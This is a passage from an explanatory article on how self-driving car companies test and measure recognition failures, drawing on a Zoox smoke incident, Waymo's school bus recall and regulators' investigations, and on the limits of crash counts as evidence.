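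The April measures did not prevent the May incidents, possibly because a closed ramp with a sign looks very different from a closed lane marked by cones, although both mean the car must stay out.

### From one incident to a test case

The Zoox fire scene shows how a team can use one incident to prevent similar ones. Zoox has not published its procedure, so the following one is an illustration.

After a car drives into smoke, engineers save the sensor recordings and run them through the same version of the software that the car was using. They compare the real scene with the object list, the predictions and the planned path at each moment. If the smoke doesn't appear in any of these outputs, the software missed it. The engineers then give the planner a corrected description in which the smoke is a blocked area. If the simulated car now stops, better recognition would have been enough to prevent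 the error. If it still drives into the smoke, the planner also needs correcting.

Next, engineers describe the triggering condition in general terms, such as "smoke that hides the road ahead, with no cones". This is broader than "smoke on this street on 20 June" but, unlike "poor visibility", specific enough to test. It mentions the missing cones because the software may have learned to recognise emergency scenes mainly by their cones, so engineers should test the same smoke with and without them. Combining four smoke densities, day and night, cones or no cones, and three speeds gives 48 test cases.

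Each case needs a pass criterion. A car at 40 km/h that reacts after half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 26 metres to stop, so it must recognise the smoke at least that far away. The tests should also include steam from a manhole, exhaust on a cold morning and light mist, so that a car that stops for every white cloud fails.

The team also searches the fleet's recordings for similar events. It could look for hard braking or calls to remote workers near known fires, or run a larger recognition network over the stored images. Searching the software's output for "smoke" would miss the events in which the software failed to report it. Zoox's finding that this was its only such event is more convincing if the company used one of the first three methods, but the recall report does not describe how it searched.

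While engineers work on the correction, the company can keep its cars away from active fires. The corrected software then has to pass the new cases, as well as variations of them that the developers have not seen. It also has to pass the old test set, which can reveal regressions. The final check has to run in a closed loop, because the original recording can't show what happens once the new software brakes earlier.

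After release, the company still has to measure how often the error occurs per encounter. Waymo's school bus recall shows that an error can continue when a correction covers only one cause.

### The school bus correction

In US states such as Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A driverless Waymo car had stopped beside a bus and then driven around it while students were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible (quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*).

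Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a different cause for the wider problem. Waymo's cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. The error was in how the car handled the bus, since it had already recognised the bus and begun to yield to it.

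Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It reported 12 related citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update was sufficient and declined to suspend service around schools.

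The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 19 by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the correction, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that bus cameras had recorded 23 violations in Austin by late January.

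NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these later cases. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

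This car had detected something that might be a school bus, but it needed help to confirm the bus and its signals. A person then gave the wrong answer. NTSB's preliminary account does not include the images that the worker saw or the software's own estimate, so the reason for the wrong answer is unknown. The incident differs from the problem that Waymo described in its recall:

| Why the car passes the bus | Evidence | Did the main November change address it? |
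|---|---|---|
| It cannot see the lights and stop sign | Waymo's account of Atlanta | No |
| It concludes that it is blocking the bus | Waymo's recall report | Yes |
| A remote worker gives the wrong answer | NTSB's account of 12 January | No |

(The November update also contained other improvements around school buses, which Waymo did not specify.)

The updated software would have passed a test based only on the second cause. A better test would require that the car never drives past a stopped school bus with active signals, whatever the reason. It would vary the viewing angle, block some of the lights, and include wrong answers from remote workers.

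A wrong answer need not be decisive. Suppose the software puts the probability of an active school bus at 90% before it asks, and remote workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability is still:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

With a one-in-six chance that children are boarding, the car should keep waiting or ask a second person.

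On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the school bus incidents came after the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is confidential. The query is meant to determine why the later incidents happened and whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA had published no findings from it when these November reports appeared.

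A correction can lower the rate of violations even if most of them happen after it. In an invented example, a fleet passes 12 buses illegally in 18,000 encounters before a correction and 20 in 75,000 encounters afterwards. The rate falls by 60%, from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 3,750, so the correction would have helped, but not enough. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened at Waymo without the number of encounters in each period.

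Waymo's reply has a similar weakness. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the company said it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run. Violations also lead to citations only if someone records and reports them. The first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to a citation.

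Waymo could provide much better evidence. Blad reports that the company told a local news station its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks would yield the 30,000 independent encounters needed to support a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, if reviewers checked every recording and found no violations.

### What crash counts can say about recognition

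When CBS News asked about the investigation for *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, Waymo claimed a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers, and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. If the comparison is fair, these figures are good evidence about the safety of the whole service. They are weak evidence about how the cars behave around school buses, because Waymo's cars could pass a bus many times before a child happened to step out, and none of the 12 cited violations would appear in a crash count.

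A crash can also happen when recognition works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is right, a better detector would hardly have helped, but a lower speed near the school might have. NHTSA is investigating the car's behaviour in school zones, including whether it kept to the speed limit.

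Crash reports are more useful for finding a weakness than for measuring it. Four similar crashes were enough to start the Tesla investigation. But nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give an error rate, because many of those cars may rarely use FSD, and fewer use it in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Calculating a rate for poor visibility would also require the miles driven in glare, fog and dust, which software cannot count reliably if it fails to detect those conditions.

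To measure recognition, companies would have to report how many times per thousand encounters their cars failed to recognise a school bus signal, a closed lane or a smoke-filled road, including encounters that ended without harm. People would have to label a random sample of the recordings, since the software's log leaves out whatever it failed to recognise.
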